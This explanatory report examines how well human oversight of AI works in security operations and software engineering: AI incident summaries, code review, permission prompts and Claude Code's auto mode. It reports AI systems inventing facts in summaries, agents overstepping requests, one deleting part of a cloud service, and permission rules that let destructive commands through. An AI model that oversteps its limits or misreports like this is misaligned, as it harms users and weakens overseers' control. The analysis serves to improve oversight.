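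Some errors would have changed what a reader did next. One AI summary gave the impression that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had already run. A manager reading it might decide that the machine didn't need further examination. Another summary contained an invented claim that the project's owner was working to improve security. An analyst noticed that a summary about an exposed key left out the finding that there was no evidence anyone had used it, which is probably the first thing a lawyer would want to know.

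The prompt told the model to stick to facts, make no assumptions, and explain what people had done, or were doing, to resolve the incident. The last instruction may have encouraged the model to invent a remedy when the ticket didn't mention one, although the study didn't test this.

The human summaries weren't a perfect standard. Analysts cited factual errors in them in only 4% of comparisons, but in 41% they praised the AI summary for being more complete. One human summary left out how the attacker got in and the fact that they had created several accounts. The researchers used a 2024 model, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

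### What joint drafting changes

In the next part of the study, analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing an AI draft and the rest from scratch. They made factual corrections to 44 of the 75 drafts. Half of the drafts needed changes to 27% or more of their text, while about a quarter barely changed.

The analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 36 drafts and harder for 13. They took 250 seconds on average with a draft and 310 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The analysts were working from closed tickets, so these times don't include handling the incident. Someone who had just investigated the case might spot errors faster, or might be too tired to look for them.

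Two other analysts then compared the edited summaries with the originals from 2022 and 2023. They preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17, and judged the two about equal in the other 17. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, because analysts may have written the originals during busy shifts, while the edited versions came from a paid experiment that asked for good summaries. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment.

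The judges' preference also doesn't show how many errors remained after editing. Edited summaries had a median length of 345 characters, almost the same as the AI drafts and well above the originals' 264. The judges may have preferred them because they contained more detail. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts could miss some invented details.

The analysts who did the editing were less enthusiastic than the judges. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought they produced better summaries with AI, five thought they wrote better ones from scratch, and three saw no difference. Several complained about the effort of checking facts. One valued writing summaries because "it forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and confirm that the original questions had been answered and every lead followed. An analyst who only corrects a draft can fix each sentence without asking whether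 the investigation was complete.

Some SOCs have already adopted AI drafting. A security engineer in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* first told the researchers that the team was testing AI drafting and didn't know whether the quality would satisfy customers, and later that it was in production. Analysts who edit these drafts should check at least three things against the ticket before a report goes out: whether the attack succeeded, what data or systems it reached, and which remedies someone has completed.

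## Design choices and code review

Teams often have no record of when they accepted an AI's design choices, whereas the ticket for a closed alert shows roughly when the team accepted the AI's output. For example, an engineer asks an assistant for a working first version, which comes with an architecture, a data model and several libraries, and colleagues start building on it. Reviewers later approve pieces of the code, but nobody asks them whether the design was right.

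### A login scheme that nobody chose

Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant to add a login to a new customer portal. The assistant writes code that gives each customer a signed token after they enter their password. The token is valid for 30 days, and the server accepts any token with a correct signature without looking anything up. The code works and passes its tests. A colleague checks that the signatures are secure and approves the code.

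The team had at least two other options. The server could have kept a list of active sessions, so that staff could end any session immediately, or the portal could have used the login service the company already ran for its other products. Neither appeared in the draft, so the reviewer never compared them. The main drawback of the tokens is that staff can't cancel them individually. If a thief copies a token, it works until it expires, unless the company changes the signing key, which logs every customer out.

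After a week, only the portal depends on the tokens, and one engineer could replace them in two days. After six months, a mobile app stores them, four other services read customers' permissions from them, and two large customers have written their own software around them. To switch, the team would have to run both schemes side by side, change every service, wait for people to update the app and persuade the two customers to rewrite their software. That might take three engineers two months. The team could instead add a list of cancelled tokens, but all five services would have to check the list on every request. The team may well keep the tokens as they are, mainly because of work that didn't exist when the assistant proposed them.

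The draft was, in effect, the decision. A different draft would have led to a different login, and the reviewer didn't have the information she needed to prefer another one. Someone later investigating a stolen token would trace it to a change called "add login". They would find a genuine approval of the code but no mention of a design choice.

A design choice is easiest to make before anyone writes code. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui et al., 2026) collects advice from developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer on how to use AI responsibly. Some developers have the AI propose several designs with their trade-offs, then pick one themselves. Others have it list its assumptions and the alternatives it rejected, which they confirm before it continues. Either habit could leave a record of the choice. However, the study relies on what developers said they want and do, so it can't show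 how often a first draft settles the design or whether these habits prevent that.

An AI's list of alternatives is also advice, and it will leave out the company's login service if the assistant has no information about it. Writing down the requirements first therefore helps. A requirement such as "Support staff must be able to cut off a stolen login within five minutes" would have ruled out the 30-day tokens, whoever proposed them.

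### Missing threats

Threat modelling means working out how an attacker could harm a system, ideally before anyone builds it. A common method, STRIDE, sorts threats into six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). The list of threats shapes the design because engineers build defences against them.

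*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested language models on threats to 5G mobile networks. One threat was eavesdropping on an internal link with neither confidentiality nor integrity protection. In almost every answer, the models labelled it as information disclosure only. According to the official 5G specifications, the same weakness can also lead to spoofing and tampering. A team that relied on this answer might encrypt the link but never add a check for altered messages. The models did better when the prompt included worked examples, but in one case this may have been because an example closely resembled the threat.

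A year later, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on 5G threats, including some models with extra training in telecommunications or cybersecurity. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor big enough for reliable threat modelling. The newest models may do better. But both studies gave the models a threat and asked for its categories, whereas a design team usually asks for the threats themselves, which leaves more room for omissions.

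A reviewer can check each threat an AI assistant lists, but to notice a missing one she has to think of it herself, which is the work she hoped the AI would save her. If the assistant lists 12 threats to a customer portal but omits token theft, she could check all 12, find them correct and reasonably conclude that the list is good.

One defence is to write a short list of threats before reading the AI's. Another is a grid with a row for each part of the system and a column for each STRIDE category. Each cell must contain a threat or a reason why none applies. An empty cell for "token, spoofing" is much easier to notice than a missing line in a list. But the grid can't reveal a part of the system that nobody put in it.

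### Review when the volume triples

Code review is a more visible check than design review, because most teams require an approval before they merge a pull request (a proposed set of code changes). But AI can produce changes faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then total volume had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

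The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and most of the other human reviews were approvals without a comment.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 at the end, which gives roughly these numbers:

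| Human review | Before, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Late in the period, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI review. Automatic approval could be open delegation if someone wrote down which changes qualified. He and colleagues recommend deciding this in advance and tracking which code people no longer review.

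Despite all this, the usual measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

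Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence of whether review still works. Reviewers help determine the merge rate, so a team that approved everything would have a high one. Reverts count only the faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. A missing permission check can sit in working code for years, and whoever finds it will often write a new fix instead. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but reverts fell as a share of pull requests because the number of pull requests rose faster.

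Flat revert rates could have several explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, human review may never have prevented many reverts, or more faults may have got through that nobody had found by April 2026. The study can't separate these explanations, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality.

Reviewers at this company didn't seem to be more lenient with AI-written code. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They were no less likely to get a human review. Review therefore seems to have thinned more because of the volume of code than because reviewers especially trusted AI code.

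*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' open-source repositories, AI-written pull requests typically had a lower rate of human review than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the 61% doesn't measure how much code went unread.

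In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. One participant described going to the line in question and forming an independent view. This is a good way to test the comment, but it won't reveal a vulnerability on a line the AI never mentioned. A quarter of developers also used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, so its ranking may determine what they read closely.

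To measure how many vulnerabilities these reviewers miss, researchers would have to give them code with known flaws, show the AI's comments or approval to a random half, and count what each group caught. A survey can't measure this. Bono's phishing trial used this design with emails, and analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed far more of the malicious emails. Code reviewers may behave differently, but they are in a similar position when an AI approves a flawed change.

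### When one tool trusts another

A reviewer may feel safer if a change has passed checks by two tools, such as a language model and a static analyser (which examines code without running it). But if the model was given the analyser's output, the two results may not be independent.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models treat such output. They collected pairs of C and C++ functions, one version with a known vulnerability and one with the fix, and asked models whether each function was safe. The models also received notes about the code, some true and some false. False assurances claimed that a missing safety check was there, and false alarms claimed that an existing check was missing. A careful reader could have refuted the false notes from the code itself.

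One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. It correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, and false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any.

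When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to check each note, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During an audit, however, it often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. Liu and Gao suggest that being told that something is missing invites a search, while being told that it is present ends one. The analysts at the university SOC similarly questioned many alarming verdicts but changed none of the benign ones.

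Suppose a static analyser misses 10 of 100 vulnerabilities, and a language model working separately misses 25. If their mistakes are unrelated, only two or three vulnerabilities will get past both tools. But if the model approves everything the analyser marks as safe, both will miss the ten that the analyser missed, and the reviewer will see two approvals for each. The models in the experiment were between these extremes, since they still caught many vulnerabilities despite the false notes. Two tools can also make the same mistake without using each other's output, for instance if the same model wrote and reviewed the code, or if both relied on the same outdated document.

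Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction raised detection under false assurances by 18 points in the first test, but the gain on new functions was smaller and not statistically significant. A separate checking step, in which the model first compared each note with the code to identify contradictions, worked better. On 300 new pairs, it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

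A team could also withhold the analyser's notes from the model and compare the two results afterwards. In the experiment, this would have reduced accuracy only slightly, because a full set of true notes raised it by only about two points for the two models tested this way. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and showed the models one function at a time, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a commercial analyser and a whole codebase.

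### Amazon and the outdated wiki

In March 2026, Amazon's website and app were down for nearly six hours after a software code error, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. The Financial Times reported that an internal document for a meeting about recent outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The reference was deleted before the meeting, Fortune (2026) noted in its account of the FT's report. The FT also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

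Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that it has updated its internal guidance and that the reports of new approval requirements are false.

In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without human intervention, and it deleted and recreated part of a cloud service, according to unnamed sources cited in Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool, but it confirms that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

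Even if Amazon's account of the March incidents is accurate, AI advice contributed to an outage, as it did to the data exposure at Meta. A rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied to the engineer's change, and a senior engineer reviewing the change might have found nothing wrong unless she knew that the wiki was out of date. A link from the tool to the wiki page, with the date of its last edit, would probably have helped more.

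Senior approval also takes time. If the reported rule exists, it gives more work to a limited number of senior engineers. At the company He and colleagues studied, a similar mismatch between the review workload and the number of reviewers led to more silent approvals. Techzine reports that Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January and that several engineers said the cuts led to more urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes.

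In October, Amazon revised its description of the software engineer's role to emphasise outcomes over the choice of tools (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that under the new guidance, employees should embrace AI but recognise when it doesn't help. This is a sensible correction. Amazon had reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, and a usage target gives engineers a reason to take the tool's advice even when they doubt it.

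### Where engineers disagree

Choudhuri and colleagues turned the experiences of 860 Microsoft developers into 35 guidelines in 2025. A year later, 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer rated them. Support was high, and across all the guidelines 89% of the ratings favoured adoption, leaving out people who were unsure. Nearly everyone wanted AI to back its claims with evidence they could check. The disagreements were mostly about what people should keep for themselves:

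| Guideline | Would adopt it | An objection or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Don't let AI make consequential design and planning decisions | 84% | AI can make logistical decisions much better |
| Don't let AI change production systems on its own | 86% | Agents need some access to production, with a person still in control |
| Have AI label its contributions | 81% | Labels weaken the developer's ownership of the code |
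| Automate routine communication, but approve consequential messages | 62% | Communication is a skill that people lose if they hand it over |
| Limit AI's role in mentoring | 61% | This should be a personal choice |

The argument about labels affects code review most directly. One developer said that knowing code is AI-generated is "critical to reviewing it more effectively". Another feared that a label would become an excuse: "not my fault, AI wrote that!" Both could be right, but labels become less useful as AI writes more of the code. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's AI label, so reviewers could hardly use it to decide where to look. One participant in the guidelines study had started labelling the human contributions instead.

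The first two objections are partly requests for open delegation. A developer who wants agents to fix routine production problems and a colleague who opposes unsupervised changes could agree if their team wrote down which fixes count as routine and what access those fixes need. Under the guidelines, each team decides this for itself.

These results probably overstate how widely developers follow such rules. Only 8.3% of the invited Microsoft developers responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Wanting to adopt a guideline is also easier than following it under a deadline. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

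Many of the guidelines also depend on people reviewing AI's work before it takes effect, and some participants doubted this could last. "Humans are not going to be able to keep up", one wrote, arguing for better automated tests of AI output. Another already had a second model review each pull request before the team saw it. That may catch mistakes the first model missed, but the team should check whether the second model reads the code itself or mostly the first model's description of it.

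## Approving an agent's actions one by one

Code review covers the changes a team is about to merge, but an AI coding agent also runs commands, reads files and installs packages while it produces those changes. Some of these actions leave no trace in the code. Many agents therefore stop for a person's approval before they run a command or change a file. A developer can see dozens or even hundreds of these permission prompts in a day.

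### What a prompt asks of a developer

Suppose an agent fixing a failing test asks to run `python3 setup.py`. To judge the request, the developer has to know what the script does, whether the task needs it, what else it could affect and whether she could undo its effects, but the prompt shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving the command lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The study analysed 290 reports about agents and files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and automatic approval of everything to 80.

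*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar mismatch across products. Agents often show the exact changes when they ask to edit a file, but the most common approval prompts are for single commands, and these usually show one raw line.

Many developers don't read each prompt closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Most respondents did look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it fails when a risky command looks harmless, as `python3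 setup.py` does.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 61% sounds worse than it is, because one type of action was enough to count. Only 21% of all respondents said they often let the agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review.

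Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Why people approve 97% of commands

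The largest set of usage figures comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people approve commands reflexively.

Most commands are harmless steps such as running a test, so even careful reviewers would approve nearly all of them.

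Developers reject plans more often than single commands, but this is also weaker evidence of closer review than it seems. A plan bundles many choices, and a developer who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan contains 16 separate choices and she has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as her rejection rate for single commands, she would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans without paying any more attention to each choice.

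Developers may also ask for changes to a plan as a matter of taste. A developer may think a plan would work but prefer a different library or a smaller change, and Claude Code lets her keep planning and say what she wants changed. Few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Someone who asks for a plan has also already shown she wants to be involved.

Still, the 39% shows that users will push back when they have something readable to respond to. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

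### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people refuse prompts that they should. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

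The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

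The testers caught few of the automatic check's mistakes in this experiment, so adding their review would have stopped only six more commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the finding that vigilance falls when errors are rare, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low refusal rate, because even early on, more than four in five testers approved the command. They may not have read it, recognised the danger, or cared what happened to a test environment.

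This last possibility makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. An engineer who sees a command that would erase her team's database has a much stronger reason to stop. She also knows which database the team needs, whereas a tester would have to work that out in an unfamiliar project. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

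People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance.

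The published figures imply that people who approved each action stopped roughly 60% of the overreach, and the AI reviewer stopped about 54%. The study was too small to establish which was better, but the AI reviewer showed no sign of the large advantage that Anthropic found.

Different conditions probably explain much of the contrast. Participants in Yan's study practised on examples first and then saw only 18 requests. The prompts described the actions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A developer who sees 100 raw commands, of which perhaps one is dangerous, has a much harder job. The two experiments also measured different things, since sending an unrequested email is less serious than running a destructive command.

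### Permissions that outlast the decision

Developers can also stop the prompts. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, don't ask again" for file edits lasts until the end of the session, but choosing it for a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) is permanent in the current project folder, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Developers can write broader rules too.

Suppose that in March a developer gets tired of approving a small test script and allows every command that begins with "python". In June, the agent writes a Python script to tidy up old customer records and runs it without asking for approval. Nobody decides whether it should delete the records, because the permission she gave with a test script in mind covers this script too. Someone investigating the loss would trace it to a line in a settings file that she may not remember writing.

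A rule can also allow more than its author expects. Some tools launch other programs. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing anything after "devbox run" also allows "devbox run rm -rf .", an instruction to delete everything in the current folder.

Broad permissions are common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that were nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be between about 24% and 48%. 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

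These choices should not be read as considered preferences. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, and that tools which learn from past approvals should not assume the user wants the same decision in future. Otherwise, a developer who clicks "allow" 40 times to meet a deadline could train the tool to stop asking for her approval.

Standing rules can work poorly even when people set them deliberately. In Yan's experiment, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the simulated day, and they approved many of the actions that went too far. Of the 148 overreaching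 actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The simulated day was too short for anyone to forget a rule, so the experiment can't show what happens when permissions stay in place for months.

### Letting an automatic check approve by default

Anthropic has responded by removing most of the prompts. On 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans began starting in "auto mode", in which the automatic check reviews actions instead of the user. By November, it was the usual starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user's own rules still apply first, but the mode suspends very broad ones such as "allow any Python command". Most file reading and editing inside the project folder proceeds without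 a check, while most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the checking model.

The argument for an automatic check is that approval prompts protect nobody if people don't read them. Some users also turn off the checks altogether because of the prompts, and for them an imperfect check is a clear improvement. Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic check either, and in the tester study its rate stayed flat however long the session lasted.

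There is some evidence that the check did not achieve its high rate by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test, an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 taken from employees' real work. In the same test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each action could do and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

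This comparison is weaker than the experiment. A model did the grading, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones nobody can tell in which mode serious harm was more common overall.

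Anthropic was testing its own product throughout and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This doesn't make the safety results wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tester study with developers working on their own projects.

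The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and doesn't claim that the check can replace a careful reviewer. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% result, because a person who sees three important requests a week has time to investigate them and may have information the check lacks, such as which customers depend on a server. Removing the routine prompts could make such careful review more realistic.

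Independent commentators have mostly accepted that constant approval prompts don't work. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that its check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, which commented on an earlier approval figure of 93%, also calls for hard limits on what agents can reach. But it notes that for many users the alternative to auto mode is no check at all, so a partial check still reduces risk. It also cites Anthropic's usage data to argue that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt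 the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Watching an agent and interrupting it is real supervision, but it comes too late for a command that does irreversible damage in a second. It also seems to catch different problems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

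### Who decides when the approval is an AI output

In auto mode, one AI model proposes an action and another decides whether it runs. In most cases, no person sees the request first.

Anthropic writes the default rules, which block actions such as production deployments and the deletion of files that existed before the session. A company's administrators can add rules for everyone, and developers can add their own. These rules are written in ordinary language, and the checking model interprets them. Anthropic warns that a developer's exception can override one of the organisation's ordinary blocks. To set a limit that no developer can lift, a security team has to use a separate "deny" rule, which applies before the action reaches the model.

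Claude Code can also draft the rules from a project's files and the commands in recent sessions. The developer then accepts or discards the draft as a whole, although she can edit individual entries afterwards. If she accepts it without reading it, the AI's advice determines which later actions need no human approval.

When the check refuses an action, the agent gets the reason first and usually looks for another way to do the task. The developer gets a notification and can let the agent try again from a list of refusals. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return.

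There is no equivalent list of doubtful approvals. A command that the check wrongly allows appears in the session's record among all the others. Developers will therefore mostly notice and correct refusals they consider unnecessary, which makes the rules looser over time. Security analysts who open only the emails that a triage agent flags have the same problem. A team could find wrong approvals by reviewing the record afterwards, but only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agents' actions.

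The developer still chooses the task, and her wording now matters more. Under Anthropic's rules, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not. So she may approve a destructive action when she types the request, before the agent has worked out what the action would affect.

She can also ask for a plan, review the finished code, and require an approval prompt for particular commands. A team might require one for every `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository. The rule matches only commands that begin with those words, so a push written differently can get past it. A team that needs a more reliable check has to add a script that inspects the whole command.

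A team can openly delegate approval to an automatic check if it decides which actions the check may approve and records the limits. But a software update may have switched a developer who never set a starting mode from manual approval to auto mode, with a single on-screen notice. Her team's procedures may still state that a person approves every command. An administrator can prevent this by fixing the starting mode for the whole organisation, or by turning auto mode off.

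## Measuring whether people still decide

Most teams can look up their agreement rate, the share of an AI system's outputs that reviewers accept unchanged, but that rate can't show whether reviewers are still making the decisions.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers approve 970. The result depends on which 30 they rejected:

| Wrong recommendations among the 30 rejected | Share of the 50 errors caught | Errors approved | Correct recommendations rejected |
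|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 30% | 35 | 15 |
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 30 |

The agreement rate is 97% in every row, the same as Anthropic reported for permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 950 of the 1,000 recommendations, or 95%, so 97% looks only slightly too high even when reviewers catch none of the errors. A rate of exactly 95% wouldn't show that reviewers catch errors either, because someone who rejects 50 correct recommendations and approves all 50 wrong ones gets the same rate.

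Changes in the agreement rate are just as hard to interpret. If an update cuts the tool's error rate from 5% to 1%, a perfect reviewer's agreement rate rises from 95% to 99%. A team that sees this rise can't tell whether the tool has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement also doesn't distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

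### Measures in order of cost

Other measures get closer to the question, but they need more data:

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast approvals | Approvals quicker than a set minimum ÷ all approvals | When the reviewer opened and decided each case |
| Edits by direction | Benign verdicts made more severe ÷ all benign verdicts; alarming verdicts made milder ÷ all alarming verdicts | The AI's output and the final record |
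| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | An independent answer for a sample of cases |
| Rejection of right advice | Correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs | The same sample |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) | A number from the reviewer before and after the advice |
| Influence | Share of cases with an outcome when the advice favours it − share when the advice opposes it | The same kind of case with opposite advice |

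A team can set a minimum review time by timing a colleague who reads the evidence as quickly as she can. Anyone who approves faster than that can't have read it all. In his CyberScoop article, Bougioukas recommends looking for long queues that people approve almost instantly, especially under pressure.

Normal review times are less informative. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent about 51 minutes on the queue and unaided analysts about 57, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the analysts with verdicts missed far more of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Review time also becomes less useful once people know that a manager is watching it, because anyone can leave a ticket open without reviewing it.

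Edits show what reviewers are willing to challenge, if the team counts edits in each direction separately. At the university SOC, analysts softened many alarming verdicts but never made a benign one more severe, a pattern that an overall count would have hidden.

An edit count doesn't measure whether the edits were right. Bougioukas argues that if a team automates 90% of its work, what matters is what happened in the 10% of cases where someone stepped in. Those cases are worth reading, but reading only them would miss the errors that nobody noticed, which are in the other 90%.

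### Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected

To find out how often reviewers accept wrong advice, a team has to know which advice was wrong. The soundest way is to pick closed cases at random, including approved ones, and have someone investigate them again without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the team has to reinvestigate about 800 cases to find 40 errors.

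*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record that takes less work to keep for AI-generated research and development work. For each defect, a company would note its severity and whether someone found it during review, between review and production, or after production. If reviewers found 12 of 20 known defects, they caught 60% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because the 20 excludes defects nobody has found yet.

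Some studies combine the two kinds of mistake into one score, the share of cases in which people follow right advice or override wrong advice. A security team most needs to know whether its reviewers catch wrong advice, and the combined score can hide this by improving when they catch no more of it. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved the combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference.

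Even with separate rates, a reviewer who accepts correct advice may have held the same view before she saw it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked people for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They leave out cases in which the first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell from these whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. Two rates remain:

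relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

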